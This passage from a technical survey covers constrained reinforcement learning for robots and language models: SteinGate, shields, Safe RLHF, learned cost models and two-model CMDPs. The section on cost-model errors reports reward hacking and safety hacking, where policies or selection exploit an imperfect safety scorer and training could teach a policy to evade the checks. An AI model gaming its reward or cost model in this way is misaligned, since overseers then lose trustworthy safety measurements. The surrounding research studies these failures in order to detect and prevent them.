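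### Checking the whole distribution of costs

Chemingui and colleagues' SteinGate method builds on CPO but replaces the test of average cost. It divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. It then measures how far a batch of these numbers departs from a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. The update improves reward if the resulting risk score is at most 0.10, and otherwise only reduces cost.

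The experiments used six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes.

| Task | CPO | Sauté | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 26% (19.2) | 56% (14.3) | 99% (9.8) |
| CarGoal | 26% (22.9) | 58% (17.5) | 99.8% (12.7) |
| PointCircle | 78% (47.2) | 99% (41.3) | 99% (46.2) |
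| CarCircle | 58% (18.2) | 99.8% (14.3) | 99.7% (16.8) |

CPO's average cost stayed close to the limit or above it during training, which means many individual episodes must have exceeded it. SteinGate almost eliminated these episodes, losing little return on the Circle tasks but nearly half on the Goal tasks. Sauté is designed to stay within the limit with probability one, but did so in less than 60% of episodes on the Goal tasks. All three ran on OmniSafe, so the doubt about that library's CPO code applies here too.

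Part of SteinGate's advantage may come from targeting a lower average cost. In its default reference distribution, episodes within the limit of 25 have an average cost of about 7, and CPO with a limit of 7 would also exceed 25 less often. If the risk function is a steep threshold at half the limit, as the published settings suggest, the reference distribution alone has a risk of about 0.11, already over the 0.10 allowed. Reward updates would then happen only through an override in the code, which skips the comparison when no episode in the batch exceeds the limit and the measured risk is low.

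That override would usually not catch the robot that causes falls, because 85% of the 16-episode batches used for the Goal tasks would contain no fall. When a batch did contain one, SteinGate would treat the fall's cost of 100 like a cost of 26. SteinGate therefore controls how often episodes exceed the limit, but not by how much.

### Shields

Because trained policies still make mistakes, Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards for when a robot is in use. A *shield* is a safeguard that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces it if it is too dangerous. A shield can also be used during training, when the policy is at its worst.

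*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates shielding in small grid worlds. The software generates a model of the environment, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and hides the unsafe actions from the agent at each step. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The shield was built to handle the opponent's worst possible moves, so the agent only had to learn how to reach the goal.

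In return, the designer needs a model, which is what reinforcement learning was meant to avoid. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) stresses that a shield makes decisions safe only within the assumed model. Recent work weakens this requirement in different ways:

- *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the transition probabilities during training, but the designer must still list the states and the possible transitions between them.
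- *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a set of plausible models and blocks anything that could be unsafe under them, which gives safety with high confidence instead of certainty.
- Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do without a complete model by learning to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. Training was considerably safer, but the protection is only as good as the prediction.

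A shield that allows a small amount of risk also has to block some safe policies. Suppose the robot starts on either of two floors with equal probability, and each floor has a shortcut with a 2% risk of an accident. If the permitted risk is 1%, a policy may use either shortcut but not both. When the robot approaches a shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other floor, so it has to block at least one of the shortcuts for all policies, even policies that use only that one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that no shield can be safe and also allow every safe policy.

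Constrained training is still useful when a shield corrects the policy's unsafe actions. Rao and colleagues point out that a policy trained without regard for safety keeps choosing actions that would cross the safety boundary, and the repeated corrections make the robot's movements jerky. A policy that already avoids most hazards needs fewer corrections, and it is less dangerous if the shield's model is wrong.

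## Learning the cost function from people, and constrained training of language models

A limit on cost, however strict, covers only the harms that the cost function counts. If the delivery robot's designer counts collisions with people but forgets guide dogs, the robot can run over guide dogs and still meet its limit, even if the algorithm works perfectly. Some critics therefore argue that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the alignment problem, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends, since a badly written cost function can be as dangerous as a badly written reward.

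Ray and colleagues give two answers to this objection. The first is that nobody has to write the cost function by hand, because the techniques that learn rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. Second, they conjecture that dividing a specification into "do"s and "don't"s makes the safety part easier to learn and to transfer to new tasks. The first answer is correct but incomplete, because a learned cost function can also be wrong. How well it meets the objection depends largely on how wrong learned cost functions tend to be and on what happens when an algorithm optimises against their errors.

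### Comparisons and safety labels

People usually find it easier to say which of two behaviours is worse than to score either one. The standard way to turn such comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person judges $y$ more harmful than $y'$ is

$$\sigma\big(C(y)-C(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$C$ is a neural network trained to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. A cost difference of 2, for example, corresponds to an 88% probability that a person picks the costlier behaviour as the worse one.

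Comparisons are enough for learning a reward, because adding 10 to the reward of every response doesn't change which policy is best. The level of a cost matters because the constraint sets a limit on it, but comparisons can't determine that level. Only differences appear in the formula, so $C$ and $C+10$ fit the comparisons equally well. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) fix the level by also asking people whether each response is safe. They set $s=+1$ for a harmful response and $s=-1$ for a harmless one, and train the network to increase $\log\sigma(s\,C(y))$, which pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

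The two kinds of data can conflict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a comparison between two harmless responses still forces the network to give one of them a higher cost. Its examples include harmless responses that a cost model of this kind scored at 0.80 and 0.70, which counted as unsafe, while the paper's own model scored them at 0.05 and 0.35. These few examples don't show how often the error occurs.

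Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, train a policy directly from human feedback, without a cost model. They argue that learning reward and cost models and then running constrained training on both compounds the errors over the long tasks common in robotics. Their method, PreSa, uses a fixed set of recorded trajectory segments. People say which of two segments performs the task better and label each one safe or unsafe. PreSa trains the policy to favour the preferred segments, with a Lagrange multiplier enforcing a minimum accuracy at telling safe segments from unsafe ones.

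In simulated control and driving tasks, PreSa matched or exceeded the safety of methods that had access to the true costs. However, much of the feedback was synthetic, with safety labels computed from those same costs. The constraint also differs from a CMDP's. It limits the error when the policy's probabilities are used to classify recorded segments as safe or unsafe, and gives the designer no direct control over how often the trained policy causes harm.

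A person can also say why they prefer one behaviour. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) first train a simulator on recordings of past driving. A user drives in it for a few minutes, making dangerous mistakes at no risk, then compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each choice. In one suggested setting, the target probability of preferring the chosen clip is 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 if the user rejected the other clip as unsafe. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1 between the clips, while a target of 1 favours as large a gap as possible.

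In tests with real users on a car-racing game, such reasons could make the car considerably safer, though sometimes its performance or another aspect of safety got worse. However, the reasons all feed into a single reward model, so the designer chooses weights rather than limits and faces the same difficulty as with fixed penalties.

### Constraints from demonstrations

A robot can also learn rules by watching people who follow them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that people choose among permitted trajectories $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R$ is the trajectory's reward. If people consistently avoid a rewarding option, a rule against it is a good explanation. The algorithm selects the constraint that excludes the trajectories with the greatest total probability without excluding any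 that people took.

Suppose human couriers can go through the lobby, the back corridor or the loading bay, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Without any rule, they would be expected to take the corridor 24% of the time, so the chance of ten couriers in a row taking it is less than one in a million. If ten in a row do take it, the algorithm infers a rule against the lobby, because forbidding the lobby raises the corridor's expected share to 73%, while forbidding the loading bay raises it only to 27%.

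The method's main weakness is that it can forbid options that people avoided for other reasons. In the example, forbidding the loading bay as well would raise the corridor's share to 100%, although the couriers may have avoided the bay only because it is slow. The algorithm therefore needs a way to reject rules that improve the fit only slightly. It also needs the rewards in advance, and every demonstration has to obey the rule. If one courier cuts through the lobby, the algorithm can't learn that the lobby is forbidden.

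*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that rewards are known. Its algorithm sorts demonstrations into groups with different goals, learns a reward for each group, and looks for rules that all the groups share. In a six-by-six grid, it was given ten trips by an expert who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks, with no labels showing which expert made each trip. It correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but also marked several harmless squares as forbidden because neither expert had visited them.

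### Evidence of transfer

The grid experiment gives some support to the conjecture about "don't"s, because one set of rules explained the behaviour of two experts with different goals. It did not test whether those rules would keep a third agent, with a new goal, safe. The rules could fail for such an agent because they wrongly marked some squares as forbidden. Avoiding these squares did not make the first two experts' routes worse, but it might rule out the third agent's best route.

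*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) provides evidence from a much larger system, a model that answers questions about images. The cost came from an existing general-purpose model not trained for this purpose. Constrained training with that cost also reduced harmful responses from 28.9% to 12.8% on an unseen set of attacks that hide the harmful request in the image. However, this is transfer to new prompts within the same task. None of these studies learned a cost function on one task, froze it and used it to train an agent for a different one, so the conjecture by Ray and colleagues remains largely untested.

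### Text generation as a constrained MDP

Most recent work on learned costs concerns language models, which fit the CMDP definition. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds one token. The start distribution is the distribution of prompts. Within a response, the transition model is known exactly, because the next state is the current text with the new token at the end. The designer doesn't know which prompts people will send or how harmful a given response is.

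In Safe RLHF, the reward and cost models read the finished response, so both signals are zero until the last token. Researchers often go further and treat the whole response as one action, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, do. The two views are compatible. *LambdaPO* (2026) writes the probability of a response as the product of its token probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is a sum over tokens. With prompt $x$ and response $y$, the problem becomes

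$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d$$

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains a language model on one reward learned from people's overall preferences. Dai and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as the first method to combine it with constrained reinforcement learning. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that can follow instructions, and repeated the following procedure three times:

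1. The current model writes three to six responses to each prompt. From the second round, the prompts include attacks that researchers wrote to expose the model's weaknesses.
2. Crowdworkers label each response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or financial crime. They then rank the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model.
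4. A Lagrangian version of PPO trains the language model on both.

The separate rankings matter because a detailed answer to a harmful question can be both more helpful and more dangerous than a refusal. With a single ranking, each crowdworker has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

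Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. As with robots, limiting the average allows very safe behaviour to offset harmful behaviour. For example, nine very safe responses with a cost of −5 and one harmful response with a cost of 10 average −3.5, which meets even the stricter limit.

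The multiplier changes by a multiplicative rule, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C-d)$$

Here $\bar C$ is a moving average of the cost. When $\alpha=0.04$, as in the later rounds, and the average cost is 5 above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by 22% but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 2%. The rule therefore reacts slowly if the model becomes unsafe after a long safe period.

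The language model trains on the reward advantage minus the multiplier $\lambda$ times the cost advantage, divided by $1+\lambda$. The division stops a large $\lambda$ from making the updates too big. A penalty keeps the model close to the one it started from. Dai and colleagues split this penalty equally between reward and cost, so its strength doesn't depend on $\lambda$.

After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. In human evaluations, the final model also gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about three times in four.

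These figures reflect the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels in each round, so they do not isolate the effect of the constraint. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights is more informative. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

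The cost model classified 96% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, and it ranked about three-quarters of pairs correctly. Replacing it with an ordinary safety classifier made the language model considerably more harmful, which suggests that the rankings add useful information to the labels.

### Why CPO's update is rare at this scale

Safe RLHF uses CPO's formalism but not its update, most likely because the update would take too much memory and computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Fisher matrix would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids storing this matrix, but it needs several vectors as long as the parameter list, each taking up 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and an extra pass through the network in each iteration.

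Memory is already scarce in this kind of training. Chittepu and colleagues note that PPO keeps the policy, a reference copy, a reward model and a value network in memory, and a constrained version adds at least a cost model. They instead use a variant of REINFORCE that needs no value network because it compares two responses to the same prompt. PPO and its relatives replace the trust region with methods that require less computation. They cap how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalise drift from the reference model.

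Noise is a second reason. Han's training used 32 responses per update. Even if all of them answered harmful prompts, and 10% were harmful, the standard error of the estimated harmful rate would be about 5 percentage points, half of Han's 10% limit. As with the small batches in Safety Gym, this error would directly affect CPO's multiplier. Training only a small set of added parameters, as Han did, makes the memory problem much less serious, but the noise remains.

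### High-confidence safety tests

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model will stay within its cost limit on new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues add a test for this in their method, HC-RLHF. The method first trains the model under a pessimistic constraint: the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit. It then tests the model on held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model.

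HC-RLHF has a proof that the chance of returning a model over the cost limit is no higher than a level the designer chooses, provided that the test averages are roughly normally distributed and future prompts resemble the old ones. With that level set to 10%, none of 30 training runs returned an unsafe model, as the theory predicts, though this would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 5%. In a separate test of five cost limits, with one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

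GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30, with the rest tied. HC-RLHF's lead in harmlessness was smaller, 46 to 29, and could be due to chance.

A more basic limitation of the guarantee is that Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. Those comparisons don't determine which responses should score below zero. The test can therefore establish that the average learned cost is under the limit, but this is weak evidence of how many responses a person would call harmful.

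### Constrained training without a value network

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular replacement for PPO that samples several responses to each prompt. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This removes the need for a value network, but dividing by the standard deviation interferes with Lagrange multipliers.

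Suppose every response to a harmful prompt has the reward $1-(1+\lambda)\,p$, where $p$ is its estimated probability of being harmful. Increasing the multiplier $\lambda$ scales the differences between rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. In Han's experiments with this version, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% under ordinary GRPO.

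Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the general case, in which the multipliers still have some effect but weight the terms incorrectly. If the designer combines reward and cost before dividing by the group's standard deviation, each term's real weight is its multiplier times its own standard deviation within the group. With equal multipliers, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.5 then counts five times as much as a cost with a standard deviation of 0.1. Changing one multiplier also changes the divisor, and so affects every other term.

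Their remedy is to standardise reward and cost separately, then apply the multipliers. They report that this kept agents closer to their limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, with equal or better task performance. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same approach for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, training them inside a learned simulator.

Han adopted this remedy and also corrected the scores that determine the multiplier. The table gives averages over three training runs, with a limit of 10% on both harmful responses and unnecessary refusals:

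| Training | Harmful responses | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Constrained, original scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Constrained, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Harmful responses nearly halved, but refusals rose on these 100 benign prompts. On a larger set of 400, refusals stayed at or below 2%.

### Other successors

Some later methods avoid reinforcement learning. *BSO* (2026) describes two that build on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on ranked pairs without a reward model. SACPO trains first for helpfulness and then for safety. SafeDPO reverses any pair in which people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then trains as usual with an extra margin for pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe response. This is much simpler than Safe RLHF, but designers cannot change the balance between helpfulness and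 safety by setting a limit and letting a multiplier adjust to it.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds a correction to the policy and multiplier updates of Lagrangian training so that the last policy, the one a company releases, also converges. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the original Safe RLHF method to models that handle images as well as text.

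*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward and cost when the model is in use. The limit can therefore be changed without retraining, but the result still depends on a learned cost.

### When the cost model is wrong

A cost model can rank responses well and still get their average level wrong. Han shows what this does to a limit. If the multiplier settles at a value between its minimum and maximum, the true rate of harm is

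$$\text{true rate}=\text{limit}-\text{bias}$$

where the bias is the model's average estimate minus the true rate. Han's scorer estimated refusals at 18% when the true rate was 2%, a bias of 16 points. With a limit of 10%, the training was therefore aiming for a refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier on refusals kept rising, and the pressure to refuse less weakened the limit on harm. A bias in the other direction is more dangerous. If a scorer underestimated harm by 16 points, a 10% limit would permit a true rate of 26%, and the training records would show nothing wrong.

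About 200 labelled responses per question were enough to reduce Han's biases to around one point. The bias on harm shifted as the policy changed, so the labels had to come from different stages of a training run. This partly answers the original objection, because anyone can check an estimated rate of harm against a labelled sample, whereas a single reward that mixes helpfulness with safety has no true value to compare it with.

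Correcting the average does not remove errors on individual responses, and optimisation can favour responses with such errors. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system that samples $N$ responses, discards those a safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response. The system then returns a harmful response with probability $1-0.99^N$, which is 63% for 100 samples and over 99% for 500, even if the filter classifies every other response correctly.

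Their experiment with a real language model found a smaller effect. They used prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the widely used filter Llama Guard, and a separate classifier to judge harm. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 256, the share of returned responses that were harmful rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different reward model and the same filter, the share fell to 6.8%.

The reward model in the first case was the helpfulness model from Safe RLHF. Its training data rewarded full answers to harmful questions, which may help explain the effect. Separating helpfulness from harmlessness gives cleaner labels, but it also means the reward model is not trained to give a lower score to a harmful response that the cost model has missed. Wachi and colleagues also tested a more cautious selection rule that limits how strongly the system favours high rewards. It reduced the effect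 with the first reward model but did worse than simple selection with the second, at 8.7%.

They studied selection among finished responses, not training. Training could make the problem worse, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the cost model misses. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a related failure in grid worlds where the agents' safety score was hidden from them. Training reliably raised the observable reward, but the safety score failed to improve and sometimes fell. The agents had settled on strategies that earned reward early on, before they discovered the safe ones.

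Evaluating a policy with the cost model used to train it does not reveal errors of this kind. Dai and colleagues had people judge the final responses, and Han used a separate model as the judge and checked it against a human annotator. The safety test in HC-RLHF uses the same cost model as its training, so a policy that has learned to exploit that model would pass.

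## Why these methods need a single transition model

Much of the theory behind the methods described so far does not apply if the designer evaluates reward under one transition model and cost under another. A badly written cost function does not cause this problem, because the result is still a valid CMDP that the methods can solve, even if the solution is unsafe.

Suppose the lobby floor is wet. The delivery robot's model includes the risk of sliding, but visitors assume the floor is dry and expect the robot to drive at its normal speed. A designer who wants the robot to meet visitors' expectations without hitting anyone has to work with both the robot's model and the visitors' model. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023) study such problems in *Safe Explicable Planning*. They call behaviour explicable if it matches what a human observer expects. They assume the observer is rational, so the most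 expected behaviour is the one with the highest return in the observer's model. The robot maximises that return, subject to a safety limit in its own, more accurate model.

Conflicting evidence can lead to a similar problem. In *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, Steimle (2019) plans treatment for blood pressure and cholesterol using two published cardiovascular risk models whose estimates differ. Steimle averages over the models, but a doctor might instead want the plan that works best under one model while keeping expected harm acceptable under the other.

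With superscripts for the two transition models, $P_1$ and $P_2$, this *two-model objective* is

$$\max_\pi\ J^{1}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C^{2}(\pi)\le d$$

### Two occupancy measures from one policy

The linear program for a CMDP uses one occupancy measure for both reward and cost. This still works if the observer and the robot disagree only about rewards, because the observer's reward can go into the objective and the robot's cost into the constraint.

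If they disagree about the dynamics, the same policy visits states at different frequencies in the two models. Each model then needs its own occupancy measure, $\rho_1$ or $\rho_2$, with its own flow equations. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang give this mismatch as the reason why the linear program does not carry over. The two measures have to come from the same policy, so dividing either one by its state totals must give the same action probabilities. For every state and action,

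$$\rho_1(s,a)\sum_{a'}\rho_2(s,a')=\rho_2(s,a)\sum_{a'}\rho_1(s,a')$$

This condition multiplies unknowns by each other, so it is not linear, and the set of pairs that satisfy it is generally not convex. Leaving it out would give a linear program again, but a useless one, because the solution would pair a $\rho_1$ for the policy with the highest reward with a $\rho_2$ for some other policy that is safe.

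Using different discount factors for rewards and costs also produces two occupancy measures, even with a single transition model. The vehicle from the earlier example receives a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 when it drives fast, and a reward of 1 and no cost when it drives slowly. Suppose the discount factor is still 0.9 for rewards but now 0.5 for costs, and the cost limit is 1. The best stationary policy drives fast half the time and has a return of 15. A policy that drives slowly on the first step and fast from then on has the same cost return but a return of 19. An algorithm that gives costs their own discount factor, as Tangri and Calliess suggest, can therefore miss the best policy if it searches only among stationary policies.

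There may even be no best policy. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent must eventually reach a target with probability one and its costs are discounted. In terms of the delivery robot, suppose it must eventually cross the lobby at a cost of 1, and waiting is free. Waiting longer always lowers the discounted cost of crossing, but the robot may not wait forever, so every permitted policy is worse than one that waits a little longer.

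### A two-step example

A problem with two states, $x$ and $y$, and two actions, $a$ and $b$, shows what goes wrong when the dynamics differ. Every run starts in $x$ and lasts at most two steps, without discounting. In model 1, taking $a$ in $x$ leads to $y$, where taking $a$ again gives a reward of 1. In model 2, taking $b$ in $x$ leads to $y$, where taking $b$ again gives a reward of 1. Any other action ends the run with no reward.

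A stationary policy takes $a$ with probability $p$ in $x$ and with probability $q$ in $y$. Its value is $pq$ in model 1 and $(1-p)(1-q)$ in model 2. The agent has to maximise its value in model 1 while keeping its value in model 2 at or above 0.25. The second requirement is an ordinary cost limit if the reward in model 2 counts as a negative cost.

The best stationary policy sets both probabilities to one half and earns 0.25 in model 1. If a policy earns exactly 0.25 in model 2, then $(1-p)(1-q)=0.25$, which gives $pq=1.25-(1-p)-(1-q)$. Two positive numbers whose product is 0.25 add up to at least 1, so $(1-p)+(1-q)$ is at least 1 and $pq$ is at most 0.25. Earning more than 0.25 in model 2 lowers this maximum.

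The Lagrangian is

$$L(p,q,\lambda)=pq+\lambda\big((1-p)(1-q)-0.25\big)$$

For a fixed multiplier, this expression is linear in $p$ and linear in $q$, so some deterministic policy maximises it. Always taking $a$ gives $1-0.25\lambda$, and always taking $b$ gives $0.75\lambda$. The larger of the two is smallest at $\lambda=1$, where both equal 0.75. The best stationary policy earns 0.25, so the duality gap is $0.75-0.25=0.5$.

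| Policy | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Always take $b$ | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin in each state | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Take $a$ in $x$ with probability 0.75, always take $a$ in $y$ | 0.75 | 0 |
| Take $a$ in $x$ with probability 0.75, then repeat the same action in $y$ | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last policy reaches the Lagrangian bound, but it needs to remember its first action. In a finite discounted CMDP, dividing its occupancy measure by the state totals would give an equally good stationary policy. Here the division gives a different policy for each model. In model 1, the agent reaches $y$ only after taking $a$, so it always takes $a$ there and $q=1$. In model 2, it reaches $y$ only after taking $b$, so $q=0$.

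The zero-gap proof from Paternain and colleagues fails at the same point. With two models, they would have to average pairs of occupancy measures, and there may be no stationary policy that produces the averaged pair. The best return is then no longer a concave function of the limit. If the agent must earn at least $c$ in model 2, the best stationary policy earns $(1-\sqrt c)^2$ in model 1. This return is 1 when $c=0$ and 0 when $c=1$, so concavity would require at least 0.75 when $c=0.25$, but the return there is only 0.25.

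Averaging the transition models themselves doesn't help either. In the average of models 1 and 2, each action leads from $x$ to $y$ half the time, and each action in $y$ gives an average reward of 0.5. Every policy therefore has a value of 0.25, including one that takes $a$ and then $b$, which gets no reward in either original model.

### What memory restores

The zero-gap argument works again if the agent can remember its history or choose between policies at random at the start of each run, provided Slater's condition still holds. Choosing between two policies at random averages their values with the same weights in both models, so the achievable pairs of values form a convex set. For example, always taking $a$ on 75% of runs and always taking $b$ on the rest also earns 0.75 and 0.25.

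With two transition models, the designer can therefore no longer have both a zero duality gap and stationary policies. This matters because the linear program and CPO both search only among stationary policies.

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying difficulty in general terms in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. Their agent has to do well in the worst of several possible environments. A policy without memory must randomise independently at each step, whereas choosing at random between two complete policies links the choices at different steps. The paper compares the steps to teammates who face an adversary and can't coordinate their coin tosses. In the two-step example, the players in $x$ and $y$ receive a reward only if they choose the same letter, and the rewarded letter depends on the model.

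One remedy is to add the missing information to the state. If the state also includes the first action, $y$ becomes two states, and a stationary policy can repeat $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses a similar remedy for a different problem, which has one transition model but separate target sets for the objective and the constraint. Stationary policies are not enough there, so the agent switches between them depending on which target it has reached. Including this information in the state makes the whole policy stationary again. In a long two-model problem, however, the state might have to include the entire history.

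The higher value may also not be worth having. If model 2 is the real world, the agent never reaches $y$ after taking $a$, because the run has already ended. Its plan to take $a$ again at $y$ raises its value in model 1 but doesn't affect anything it will do. If model 1 represents an observer's expectations, much of the improvement therefore comes from behaviour the observer will never see.

### How hard multi-model problems are

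With one transition model, maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda C$. With two models, the objective is a weighted sum of values from different models. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, study this kind of problem for any finite number of models with known weights and show that it is NP-hard. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*, report that it is NP-hard for both finite and infinite horizons.

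Steimle's thesis gives a proof for policies without memory and credits Le Tallec with an earlier one. The proof builds one model for each clause of a logical formula. Each state stands for a variable, and the two actions set that variable to true or false. A policy avoids a final cost in a model only if its choices satisfy that model's clause. Because the policy is the same in every model, it avoids the cost in all of them only if its choices satisfy the whole formula. Finding an assignment that does so is a standard NP-complete problem.

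Allowing memory can raise the achievable value, but it makes the problem PSPACE-hard, which is generally thought to be harder still. Steimle relates the problem to partially observable MDPs, because the agent sees the ordinary state but not which model is correct, and its history provides clues. In one example, the agent passes through a different state in each model before reaching a common state where it must act. An agent that remembers the earlier state always earns 1, while one without memory earns only the weight of the likelier model, or 0.5 if the weights are equal.

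Dynamic programming runs into the same difficulty, because the best action in a state can depend on how the agent behaves earlier. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, express this dependence with weights that give the joint probability of each model and state under the current policy. If the two models in the two-step example are equally likely, the weights in $y$ are $p/2$ for model 1 and $(1-p)/2$ for model 2, so the better action in $y$ is $a$ when $p$ is above one half and $b$ when it is below. In an ordinary MDP, the best action in $y$ would not depend on $p$.

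Gradient methods can also converge to a suboptimal policy. Su and Petrik note that policy gradients converge to the best policy in ordinary MDPs with finitely many states and actions, but that we can't expect this with several models, because the problem is NP-hard. In the two-step example with a multiplier of 2/3, always taking $a$ maximises the Lagrangian. But if $p$ and $q$ both start below 0.4, the gradient lowers them both, and training ends with a policy that always takes $b$.

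Constraints also make the search harder. Steimle proves that with no constraints, when the goal is a weighted sum over a finite horizon, some deterministic policy is always best among those without memory, so a computer can search a finite, though often enormous, list. With a limit in one of the models, the best policy may have to randomise. In the two-step example, the only deterministic policy without memory that meets the limit always takes $b$, which earns nothing in model 1.

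Bovy and colleagues study how hard this randomisation is to compute. Deciding whether a policy can reach a required value in every environment is complete for the class *existential theory of the reals* if the agent's action may depend only on the current observation and the time. Problems in this class can be reduced to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and the class lies between NP and PSPACE. The two-step example gives a small system of this kind, $pq\ge0.25$ and $(1-p)(1-q)\ge0.25$. The hardness result holds even when the agent observes every state and no transition is random.

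More memory can make planning easier. Bovy and colleagues prove that if the agent can't observe the state at all, planning is NP-complete when the agent has at least as many memory states as there are environments. For any fixed ratio of memory states to environments below one, planning is as hard as the existential theory of the reals. The extra memory lets the agent choose a complete action sequence at the start and follow it. This advantage disappears in general partially observable problems, because the agent may need the same memory to store its observations.

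These proofs show that no efficient method is likely to solve every multi-model problem, but they are less informative about problems with exactly two models. Steimle's proof uses one model for each clause, so the number of models grows with the formula. Many two-model problems may also be easy in practice, for example because the models differ in only a few states. Su and Petrik recommend policies without memory for practical use because such policies are easier to compute and deploy. In their tests, their algorithm, which does not use history, found better policies than existing algorithms that do.

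### A version of CPO's step for two models

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang conclude that existing solution methods for CMDPs don't apply to two-model problems. This is right for the linear program, but too strong for CPO's individual updates. Each bound from Achiam and colleagues compares two policies under one transition model, but the bounds for return and cost return can use different models. Corollary 1 can bound the change in return under model 1, while Corollary 2 bounds the change in cost return under model 2.

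This suggests an update that combines two batches of experience. The reward gradient $g_1$ comes from trajectories in model 1, and the cost gradient $b_2$ and constraint gap $c_2$ come from trajectories in model 2:

$$\max_x\ g_1^Tx\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_2+b_2^Tx\le0,\quad \tfrac12x^TH_1x\le\delta,\quad \tfrac12x^TH_2x\le\delta$$

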